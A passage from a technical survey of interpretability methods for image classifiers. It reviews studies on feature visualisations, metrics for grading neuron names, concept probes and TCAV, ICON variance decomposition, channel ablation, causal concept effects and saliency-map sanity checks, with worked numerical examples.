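In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent on every model. They scored lower on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, and on a vision transformer than on InceptionV1. Photographs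 helped more than synthetic pictures on every model tested with both.

They then made the test slightly harder for two ResNet-50 networks by keeping the same reference images but choosing test photographs from less extreme points in the channel's range. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activations, and with synthetic pictures people did little better than chance. The activations had a single smooth distribution, with no separate group of extreme values. This counts against the objection that the harder test was unfair because a channel could respond to one thing at its strongest and to another at lower levels. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore conclude that people's understanding of a channel's overall behaviour is quite limited.

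Channels in the same network differed a lot in how easy they were to read, and it is unclear why. Whether a channel responded in one small region of the image, or to few images, did not reliably predict people's accuracy.

### Do synthetic pictures pass through the layers as photographs do?

If a synthetic picture for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units as those photographs in each layer. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this with synthetic pictures for the output units of InceptionV1, because each of those units stands for a known class. At every layer, they ranked the units from most to least active for each image, then measured how similar the rankings were between two images. The two images were photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, or a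 photograph and a synthetic picture of the same class.

To make the layers comparable, the results are rescaled so that pairs from the same class score 1 and pairs from different classes score 0. For example, if the rank correlation at some layer is 0.5 for two cats, 0.2 for a cat and an airplane, and 0.26 for a cat and the synthetic cat, the rescaled score is (0.26 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.2. The synthetic cat's similarity to a real cat is then a fifth of the way from the different-class level to the same-class level.

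In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity score was close to zero. The activations for the synthetic cat differed from those for a real cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of an airplane or a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Low scores in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, since a picture can have unusual colours and edges and still show a cat. But the scores stayed low in layers that Olah's group describes as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble real cats. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. The check covers only output units, so pictures of channels in the middle of the network might score higher or lower.

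They also found that someone with access to a network can change its synthetic pictures without changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What the strongest response reveals about the rest

A perfect optimiser would not remove the difficulty. Suppose someone knows exactly which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and how strongly it responds to each. Geirhos and colleagues ask how well that person could predict the response *f*(*x*) to any other image *x*. Guessing halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than

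(*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ)/2

They prove that no other rule is guaranteed to do better. For any unit in a neural network and any prediction rule, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same maximum and minimum responses, for which the rule is wrong by at least this much on some image. The person isn't even guaranteed to predict correctly whether a response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

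Activation maximisation can produce the same picture for two units that respond differently to other images. For example, two units might each take only two pixels, *p* and *q*, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first computes 0.9*p* + 0.1*q* and the second 0.1*p* + 0.9*q*. Both give 0 when the pixels are black and 1 when they are white, so activation maximisation produces an all-white picture for both. But when *p* is white and *q* is black, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

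So there is no guarantee even for a unit that is a simple weighted sum of two or more inputs. There is a guarantee for a weighted sum of a single input and for a unit that always gives the same output. If the response is known to change slowly enough from one image to the next, we can also tell which extreme it is closer to.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training does not produce arbitrary units. People did better than chance with synthetic pictures, so the pictures carry some information about real channels. But deciding how far to trust them requires other evidence, such as photographs that activate the channel moderately. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real images as well.

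### Eighteen ways to grade a name

A name has the advantage that researchers can check it against any image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of the many measures they have used to do this. Each measure compares how strongly the channel responds to each image with whether the named concept is present in it.

The first example is a channel that responds only to pets. Of the six test images, those of two dogs and a cat activate the channel, while those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo do not. Recall is the share of activating images that show the concept. Precision is the share of images showing the concept that activate the channel. IoU is the overlap ratio from Network Dissection, counted here in images instead of pixels.

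| Proposed name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For "dog", recall is 0.67 because two of the three activating images show a dog, and precision is 1 because both dogs activate the channel. Recall is the same for "pet" as for "animal", which is too broad, and precision is the same for "pet" as for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three measures, only IoU is highest for the right name, "pet", alone.

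A channel name can score well in an evaluation and still be too broad or too narrow. In the most common kind of study, people see the images that activate a channel most and judge whether its name fits, which measures only recall. The raters who checked Network Dissection's names for AlexNet worked this way, so they had no reason to reject a name that was too broad. SIEVE's activation rate instead measures a name's precision on generated images, so a name that is too narrow can score well.

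Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two tests that any measure should pass. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the correct concept's labels, as if the name were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random images until the concept has twice as many, as if the name were too broad. A measure passes each test if its score falls.

For example, suppose 10 of 20,000 images show pets and exactly those 10 activate the channel. Accuracy is the share of images where the channel's activation matches the label.

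| Labels | Recall | Precision | IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half missing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99975 |
| Twice as many | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |

Accuracy barely changes because almost all the images neither show a pet nor activate the channel. The researchers required a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so accuracy fails both tests here. They ran the tests on real units in vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a measure's score had to drop for more than 90 percent of units every time. Five measures did:

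- correlation between activations and labels
- cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists
- AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold
- IoU

The table shows how often the score fell on real units for some measures. The CoSy benchmark uses inverse AUC as its score.

| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
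|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts, which are typical of channels that respond to few images. The names LINE gave to channels did very well on CoSy but correlated only weakly with activations on real photographs. The weak correlation deserves more weight than the CoSy result because correlation passes both tests and inverse AUC does not.

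Deleting and adding labels at random is artificial, but replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave almost the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each measure scores right names above wrong ones for units whose meaning they knew, such as those in the output layer. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, while IoU got 0.81 and recall 0.67. Cosine similarity came a close second, but the researchers have some reservations about it because it is sensitive to a channel's average activation.

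### How much of a channel does the best name describe?

The same group then used correlation in a study with human raters, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). For 100 channels from the last block of a ResNet-50, they asked people which images contained each named concept. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per name. They cut this to 72 cents by mostly choosing images that strongly affect the correlation and by combining the answers with predictions from an image-text model.

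Names from Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, at 0.21. This method, by two of the same researchers, fits a channel's whole range of activations instead of only the highest ones. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.18 and Describe-and-Dissect with 0.17. A name with a correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in a channel's activation. Raters made errors about 13 percent of the time in a pilot study, so the true correlations may be higher, but probably not high enough to change the conclusion.

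Linear Explanations can also describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. In an automatic evaluation of the same layer, the version that uses class labels scored 0.18 with one concept per channel and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. A single concept therefore doesn't cover everything the channels respond to, and even several concepts leave most of the variation unexplained.

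### Do the names stay the same?

Every method for naming channels depends on the images researchers use. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random samples from one image collection, with some images repeated and others left out, and named each channel once from each sample. The table shows how often a channel received its most frequent name.

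| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 27.8% | 53.7% |
| Vision transformer | 91.3% | 51.2% |

Network Dissection needed an average of seven names per ConvNeXt channel to cover 90 percent of the samples. The size of the collection also affects the names. As Yan and colleagues increased it from 100 to 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect's name for one ResNet-50 channel moved between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage". These names are related, so a changed name does not always mean a changed interpretation.

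They also prove a limit on how far chance can mislead the choice. With probability 1 − *δ*, the chosen name's true score is at most 2*r* below that of the best available name. For accuracy,

*r* = √(ln(2*C*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

where *C* is the number of candidate names and *n* the number of images. For IoU the formula is similar, but *n* counts only the images that activate the channel or show the concept. With 1,200 candidates, *δ* = 0.05 and 500 such images, 2*r* is about 0.21. Network Dissection's airplane channel had an IoU of only 0.09, so a guarantee this loose says little about whether a typical name is the best one. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 50,000 such images.

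A method can name a channel consistently and still describe it poorly. Network Dissection was most consistent on the vision transformer, but its names for that type of network had an average correlation of only 0.03 in the automatic evaluation by Oikarinen and colleagues. They point out that the method was designed for channels with a grid, which may partly explain the low correlation.

### Rotating the channels

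If a channel's name describes so little of its behaviour, channels may not be the right units to name. The main evidence for naming channels is the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues, who randomly mixed the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer and found far fewer recognisable concepts in the mixtures than in the original channels. Earlier researchers had compared the images that most activate single channels with those that most activate random mixtures, and had seen no difference.

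A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. In the toy layer, the stripes average is 1.5 and the legs average is 1. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (stripes + legs)/√2 = 1.77 and (legs − stripes)/√2 = −0.35. The zebra weights of 2 and 1 become 2.12 and −0.71. The two new channels contribute 3.75 + 0.25 = 4 to the logit, as before, but neither now stands for stripes or legs alone.

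Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a real network can work with rotated channels. They retrained AlexNet's top layers on rotated and unrotated versions of the same activations, and accuracy was 51.7 percent with rotation and 51.9 percent without. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of recognisable concepts fell in both. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a rotated channel looked as consistent as before. The difference appeared only in the IoU over the whole collection, which may be why the earlier researchers missed it.

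Channels probably have a special status because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Reordering channels or multiplying them by positive numbers has the same effect before a ReLU as after it, but rotating them does not. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tested this by repeating the rotation on three networks. The number of recognisable channels fell in an ordinary ResNet-50, stayed the same in a ResNet-50 retrained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU there. Even before the rotation, the last two networks had far fewer recognisable concepts than the ordinary ResNet-50, which may help explain why people found ConvNeXt harder to read and why its names were so unstable.

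The same work connected the lower layers of one small network to the upper layers of another, separately trained one through a simple conversion step. When this step could only reorder and rescale channels, the combined network came within 10 percentage points of the originals' accuracy at all but one of the layers tested. When it could mix channels freely, the combined network almost matched the originals' accuracy. So separately trained networks develop partly corresponding channels, but some of what they share is spread across several channels.

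### Combining channels

A random rotation is a weak baseline, because nobody looking for a concept's direction chooses one at random. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single channels with directions fitted to each concept, using the same labelled images as Network Dissection and working mainly with AlexNet. For each of 682 concepts, they found the channel whose strongest responses best outlined the concept. They then trained a weighted combination of all the layer's channels to outline the concept, and scored both on images not used for fitting.

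On average, the combinations did better than single channels for every type of concept, both at outlining concepts and at detecting whether an image contained them. For some colours they were up to four times as good. Most types of concept needed only some of a layer's channels. In the fifth layer, which has 256 channels, outlining worked best with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Net2Vec* recommends 16 for objects, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses that number in its comparisons.

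A concept can require several channels even if each channel has only one meaning. InceptionV1, for example, has separate channels for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads, so outlining "dog's head" takes at least two. The labels may be broader than what the channels detect. But Fong and Vedaldi also found that many channels help to encode several different concepts, which is evidence against one meaning per channel. They add that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network needs, an argument later developed in work on the superposition hypothesis.

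The two experiments do not conflict, because random mixtures of channels are worse than single channels, while fitted combinations are better. In a network with ReLUs, single channels are a sensible place to start, because some have recognisable meanings and finding them requires no training. For a particular concept, a direction is usually better, although fitting one requires labelled examples and, like any probe, it may pick up information the classifier never uses.

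## Does the classifier use the concepts that can be read from it?

Suppose the toy head's weights on grass were zero for both classes. A probe could still recover the amount of grass perfectly, because the grass channel would be unchanged, but neither logit would depend on it. The zebra logit would be 3 + 1 = 4 whether the animal stood in a meadow or on sand.

A probe alone cannot show what the classifier uses. TCAV also measures how the logit changes as activations move in the concept's direction, but this helps only if the direction represents the intended concept. If most photographs of grass also show grazing animals, "grass" can get a high score because of the animals' legs.

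### Probes that never had an example of the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can detect an object using only features correlated with it. They used a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled "horse". They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses, so its training data contained no horses.

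On real test images, the second kind of probe was right 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

The high similarity partly results from the method, because the first probe selected the second's training images. A false positive may also share more than scenery with the concept. For example, a cow mistaken for a horse has four legs and a coat, which are reasonable evidence for a horse. Even so, a probe can come close to normal accuracy without having learned the concept.

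A second experiment tested the role of the background directly. The researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that did not contain the concept. They also measured how much of the positive evidence in each probe's score came from inside the object's outline. They compared four designs:

- an ordinary probe
- the difference of means
- an outline probe, trained to match the object's outline on the layer's grid
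- an equal mixture of the ordinary and outline probes

Each design had either a separate weight for every position in the grid or one weight per channel.

| Probe | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Per position | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | Per channel | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means | Per position | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
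| Difference of means | Per channel | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Outline | Per position | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline | Per channel | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Mixture | Per position | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| Mixture | Per channel | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Using one weight per channel helped in nearly every comparison, probably because a probe with fewer weights is much less likely to fit a coincidence. Outline probes performed best with new backgrounds but were worse on ordinary images, and they need outlined training examples. The difference of means performed worst with new backgrounds, although it had recovered known directions well in the tests by Pahde and colleagues. This is probably because it cannot correct for a biased set of examples, which is a known limitation.

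Pasted objects look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy, and small objects can contain only a small part of the evidence. The directions do have some of the expected effect. Moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the output for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, and for most other classes about half the time. In several late layers, however, the effect showed no clear difference between dog breeds and other classes.

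### Layers, related concepts and positions

TCAV users have to choose a layer, and Nicolson and colleagues show that this choice can change the conclusion. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, probes for stripes were more than 96 percent accurate at every layer tested. At one late layer, the TCAV scores implied that stripes raise the output for tigers and leopards, but at earlier layers they implied no effect.

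They also prove that a step along a direction in one layer can have the same effect on every image as a fixed step in a later layer only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step. A ReLU can violate this condition. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(*a* − 1). Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result from 1 to 2, but adding 1 to an activation of 0 leaves the result at 0. Steps along the "stripes" directions in two layers are therefore different tests, even when both probes are accurate.

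To find out how often the tests conflict, the researchers scored how well the layers agreed for 16 concepts and 6 classes. A score of 1 means all layers agree on whether the concept raises or lowers the logit, and 0 means they are evenly split. The average was 0.87, but 14 percent of the scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning that in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

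A direction can also mix related concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles could be red. The direction for "red" became more similar to the direction for "triangle", and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle", which depends only on texture and shape. They conclude that the score is misleading, because the classifier recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. The classifier therefore did not require red, but it may still have used red as extra evidence, because every red shape in the training images was a triangle.

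Finally, a direction can depend on position, because an ordinary CAV has a separate weight for each place in the grid. Example images with stripes on the left produce a direction for "stripes on the left", which can be useful. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, that direction had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance.

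All of these problems appeared when the researchers tested whether a melanoma classifier relies on rulers. The TCAV score at one layer suggested that a ruler raises the output for melanoma, while the score at another layer suggested that a ruler lowers it. The probes at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either.

The probes for medical concepts did worse, with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy when the contrast images were random. Contrasting each concept with images labelled as lacking it raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent. But the directions for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often among the most similar, probably because both probes had the same contrast images. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical directions gives meaningful scores. They recommend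 testing several layers, comparing the directions of related concepts and mapping each direction's weights across the grid.

### ICON: dividing a layer's variance among concepts

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of these failures to testing one concept at a time. Its method, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts and the class label together, and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each one explains.

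The first step, partial least squares, finds a weighted combination of the concepts and a weighted combination of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. The program subtracts what this pair explains and looks for the next pair, until a new pair adds almost nothing. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by the size of their weights. It assigns the top concept all the variance that concept can explain, and each later concept only the variance it adds. It reports the variance that no concept explains as a separate share, so the shares add up to 1.

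For example, suppose a layer has a single activation, which correlates 0.8 with "lens" and 0.4 with "ruler", and the two concepts correlate 0.5 with each other. Tested separately, lens explains 0.8² = 64 percent of the variance and ruler explains 0.4² = 16 percent. But 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so ruler's entire correlation with the activation can come from its association with lens. ICON attributes 64 percent of the variance to lens and none to ruler, leaving 36 percent unexplained.

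Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images, using 90 small convolutional networks. They defined 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. Because the images were artificial, they could vary each concept in the generating process and measure how much of a layer's variance it caused. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at the two hidden layers tested, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the final logit, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON.

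As irrelevant concepts became more correlated with relevant ones, the linear probes' importance scores for the irrelevant concepts rose at least eightfold, while ICON's scores barely changed. The comparison somewhat favours ICON because the correct answer is a share of variance, and probe and TCAV scores measure something else, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge.

They then trained VGG-16 networks to classify skin lesions. They trained one on clean images and the others on datasets in which they had pasted the dark outline of a microscope lens onto between 10 and 90 percent of the melanoma images. On the same test set, ICON's share for the lens at the logits rose from about zero for the clean network to 43 percent for the network trained with the most lenses.

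They then tested only the clean network, using test sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. This network's training images contained no lens, so it could not have learned the lens as a shortcut. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the lens less than 1 percent, but the linear probe gave it up to 12 percent. The probe's score rose with the correlation in the test set, although the network stayed the same. In a similar test with a timestamp that was absent from every network's training images, ICON again stayed below 1 percent, while the difference of means gave the timestamp about 9 percent and the usual CAV gave it between 0.5 and 11 percent.

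This is good evidence that ICON avoids one kind of false alarm. But a dark ring could still change the output of a network that had never encountered one. Comparing the clean network's outputs on the same photographs with and without the lens would have checked this directly.

### Variance in a layer is not an effect on the decision

ICON's shares can be accurate without showing what the classifier uses. In the toy head with a grass weight of zero, stripes have a weight of 2 and legs a weight of 1. If the averages for stripes, legs and grass vary independently and by the same amount, each accounts for a third of the layer's variance. Their contributions to the zebra logit's variance are proportional to their squared weights, so stripes account for 80 percent of it, legs for 20 percent and grass for none.

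The artificial images show the same pattern. Concepts that were visible but irrelevant to the label made up 72 to 84 percent of the true importance at the earlier hidden layer, but only 1 or 2 percent at the logit. A concept's large share in a hidden layer may therefore mean only that the network has not yet discarded it. Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through several layers up to the output. In the skin-lesion networks, both the clean network and one trained with lenses represented the lens in their early layers, but only the one trained with lenses still represented it near the output.

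Even at the logit, variance is an imperfect measure of influence because it depends on how common a concept is. A ruler that appears in 1 percent of images and adds 5 to the logit explains about as much variance as a hair colour that appears in half of them and adds 1, even though the ruler could decide the diagnosis whenever it appears.

ICON's way of dividing shared variance can also hide a shortcut. If two concepts almost always occur together, ICON assigns nearly all of their shared variance to the one with the slightly larger weight. The class label is included in this division alongside the concepts, so it could receive the variance that a closely correlated shortcut shares with it. Rane and colleagues tested their shortcut-trained skin-lesion networks on images where lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30, so their experiment does not show how serious this problem is.

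The percentages above for the lens and timestamp are shares of only the explained variance. In the clean skin-lesion network and one trained with the lens on 40 percent of melanoma images, all the concepts and classes together left about 80 percent or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer. This unexplained variance may come from missing concepts or from concepts that the layer does not represent linearly, and ICON cannot separate the two.

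ICON only detects associations, so Rane and colleagues advise following it with other tests. They did this for a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60 percent accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

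### Switching channels off

A more direct test is to change something inside the network and observe the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for single channels. They first measured how selective each channel is for its favourite class:

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

where *μ*₁ is the channel's average activation on that class and *μ*₂ its average on all the others. A channel that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5. They then fixed each channel at zero and measured how much worse the network became.

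In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage (correlation −0.43). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining networks through highly selective channels might be misleading, though they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features such as stripes.

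Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They switched off a channel that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. With 365 classes, even a drop of 23 percentage points in one lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Switching off a channel that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 percent.

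More than half the channels in the fifth layer, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percent. With 365 classes, some class will always do worse by chance, but the classes that lost the most accuracy generally matched what the channel responds to. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity does not predict a channel's importance to overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest drop in a single class. The two results are compatible, and the second is more relevant to explanation because users usually want to know why the network chose a particular class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found some channels that matter to most classes, some that matter to a few and some that hardly matter.

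However, the network may have used a channel even if removing it changes nothing. If two channels both detect stripes and either is enough for the label "zebra", the label changes only when both are removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed channels in groups, each time adding the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percent on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 percent. Removing random groups had a negligible effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that removing channels after training cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective channels, because it might have done as well with a different arrangement.

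Switching off a channel also removes everything else it carries, as with the VGG-16 channel that responded to both watermarks and a puma's whiskers.

The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a channel's activations with their average did more damage than replacing them with zero, possibly because a ReLU often outputs zero, so zero may be a more normal input for later layers. With either value, the rest of the network may receive a combination of activations that no real image produces. Deleting regions of an image creates a similar problem.

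### Changing the concept in the image

Another option is to leave the network alone and change the image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept *C* on a classifier's output *f* as

CaCE = E[*f*(image) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(image) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here E is the average over images, and "do" means that the concept is set while the rest of the image-making process stays the same. Comparing existing photographs with and without the concept can give a different result. Suppose a classifier ignores grass and gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 for zebras and 0.1 for other animals. If zebras appear in 80 percent of the photographs with grass and 20 percent of those without, the average probability is 0.74 with grass and 0.26 without. The difference of 0.48 arises only because zebras appear more often in the photographs with grass. Adding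 grass to the same pictures would not change the probabilities, so the CaCE is 0.

Swapping the laterality markers on the COVID-19 X-rays was an intervention of this kind. It worked well because the markers are small and can be moved without changing the anatomy. Most concepts are harder to isolate. A program that adds grass to a photograph may also hide the animal's hooves, change the light or leave editing artifacts, and the measured effect includes the effects of all these changes. The definition therefore refers to a particular process for making images.

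The result also depends on whether *f* is a logit or a probability. In the original toy head, grass affects the logit but not the probability. CaCE is an average, so it can be zero for a concept that raises the output in half the images and lowers it by the same amount in the other half.

### Which sets of concepts fix or change the output?

Testing one concept at a time can miss concepts that matter only in combination. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when everything else is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no concept can be left out without losing that effect.

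In the earlier zebra image, either of two pairs of features was enough for the label, so the abductive explanations are {stripes, legs} and {mane, tail}. The four contrastive explanations each contain one feature from each pair, such as {stripes, mane}. Every contrastive set must contain something from every abductive set, because otherwise erasing it would leave a sufficient set intact. One of the work's search algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds of explanation together.

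Strictly, an abductive set must preserve the prediction whichever of the other concepts are present. With 20 other concepts, that means checking more than a million combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the classifier away from its original prediction. They can then erase all the other concepts together and run the last part of the network once.

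They report evidence for the assumption in their networks, but the assumption can fail when a concept counts against the predicted class. Suppose stripes favour zebra over horse by 2 and a mane by 1, while legs favour horse by 2. Zebra wins by 1 with all three present and also with only the mane, so the quick check accepts the mane as sufficient. But with the mane and legs present and the stripes still removed, horse wins by 1.

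To erase a concept, the method needs its direction. It gets this from CLIP's representation of captions that mention the concept, so nobody has to label images. For other networks, it learns a linear conversion from the network's activations to CLIP's and another one back. Canizales and colleagues compared three ways of erasing:

- Ortho, their own method, makes the activations' overlap with the erased concept zero and keeps their overlap with every other listed concept the same.
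- SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concepts and leaves out the erased one.
- LEACE changes the activations as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect the concept from them.

Each method can change more than the concept it is meant to erase. On VGG19, SPLiCE often changed the prediction before any concept had been erased, because its sum of concepts did not match the original activations closely enough. The researchers therefore did not use it for that network.

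Ortho can mislead even when it meets its own conditions exactly. In the original toy layer, the averages are 1.5 for stripes, 1 for legs and 2 for grass. Suppose the concepts include "grass", with direction (0, 0, 1), and "grazing", with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The overlap with "grazing" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. To remove grass while keeping that overlap, Ortho has to raise legs from 1 to 3.67. Zebra's lead over horse then falls from 3.5 to 0.83, so grass appears to be strong evidence for zebra, even though setting the grass channel to zero would have left the lead at 3.5.

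The researchers applied the method to CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19, using everyday photographs and satellite images. They looked for explanations shared by a group of images, such as all the trucks that a network misclassified. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but in most groups ten or fewer were enough to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. When the researchers split a group randomly into two parts, the most common explanations in one part usually recurred in the other.

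This consistency makes it unlikely that the explanations arose by chance in single images, but it does not show that the concept names are right. Erasing a concept could disturb the same other concept every time, which would also give consistent results. When CLIP correctly labelled satellite images as "annual crop", "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations that covered the most images. CLIP may rely on a feature of the fields, such as dark soil, whose representation resembles its direction for "coal", or erasing "coal" may have also removed other information that CLIP uses. VGG19 had the highest share of implausible explanations, and Canizales and colleagues suggest that the conversion to and from CLIP may be responsible, rather than the network itself.

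## Do heatmaps show what the classifier relied on?

For an ordinary photograph and trained network, nobody independently knows which regions produced the prediction, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. Some randomize the network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes. Others remove the marked pixels and measure how the output changes, or build images in which they know what determines the label. Researchers have also proved limits on what certain heatmaps can reveal.

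### Scrambling the network

Some published heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) treated this as a warning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working towards the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained another network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. That network has learned nothing about what the images show, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

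Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and its maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, hardly changed either. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found a bug in the code that had kept both kinds of map identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own experiments, guided backpropagation maps still did not depend on the last layer, which is enough to fail the layer randomisation test because that layer determines the class.

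Heatmaps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input still showed a recognizable bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. But the signs of the heatmap values had changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomization fell to about zero almost at once. The bird stays visible because the image is one of the two factors being multiplied. On a handwritten digit with a black background, for instance, every background pixel is zero, so the product outlines the digit whatever the gradients are.

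Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on how one measures similarity. On Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps scored as high as guided backpropagation's on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

### Why some relevance rules ignore the last layers

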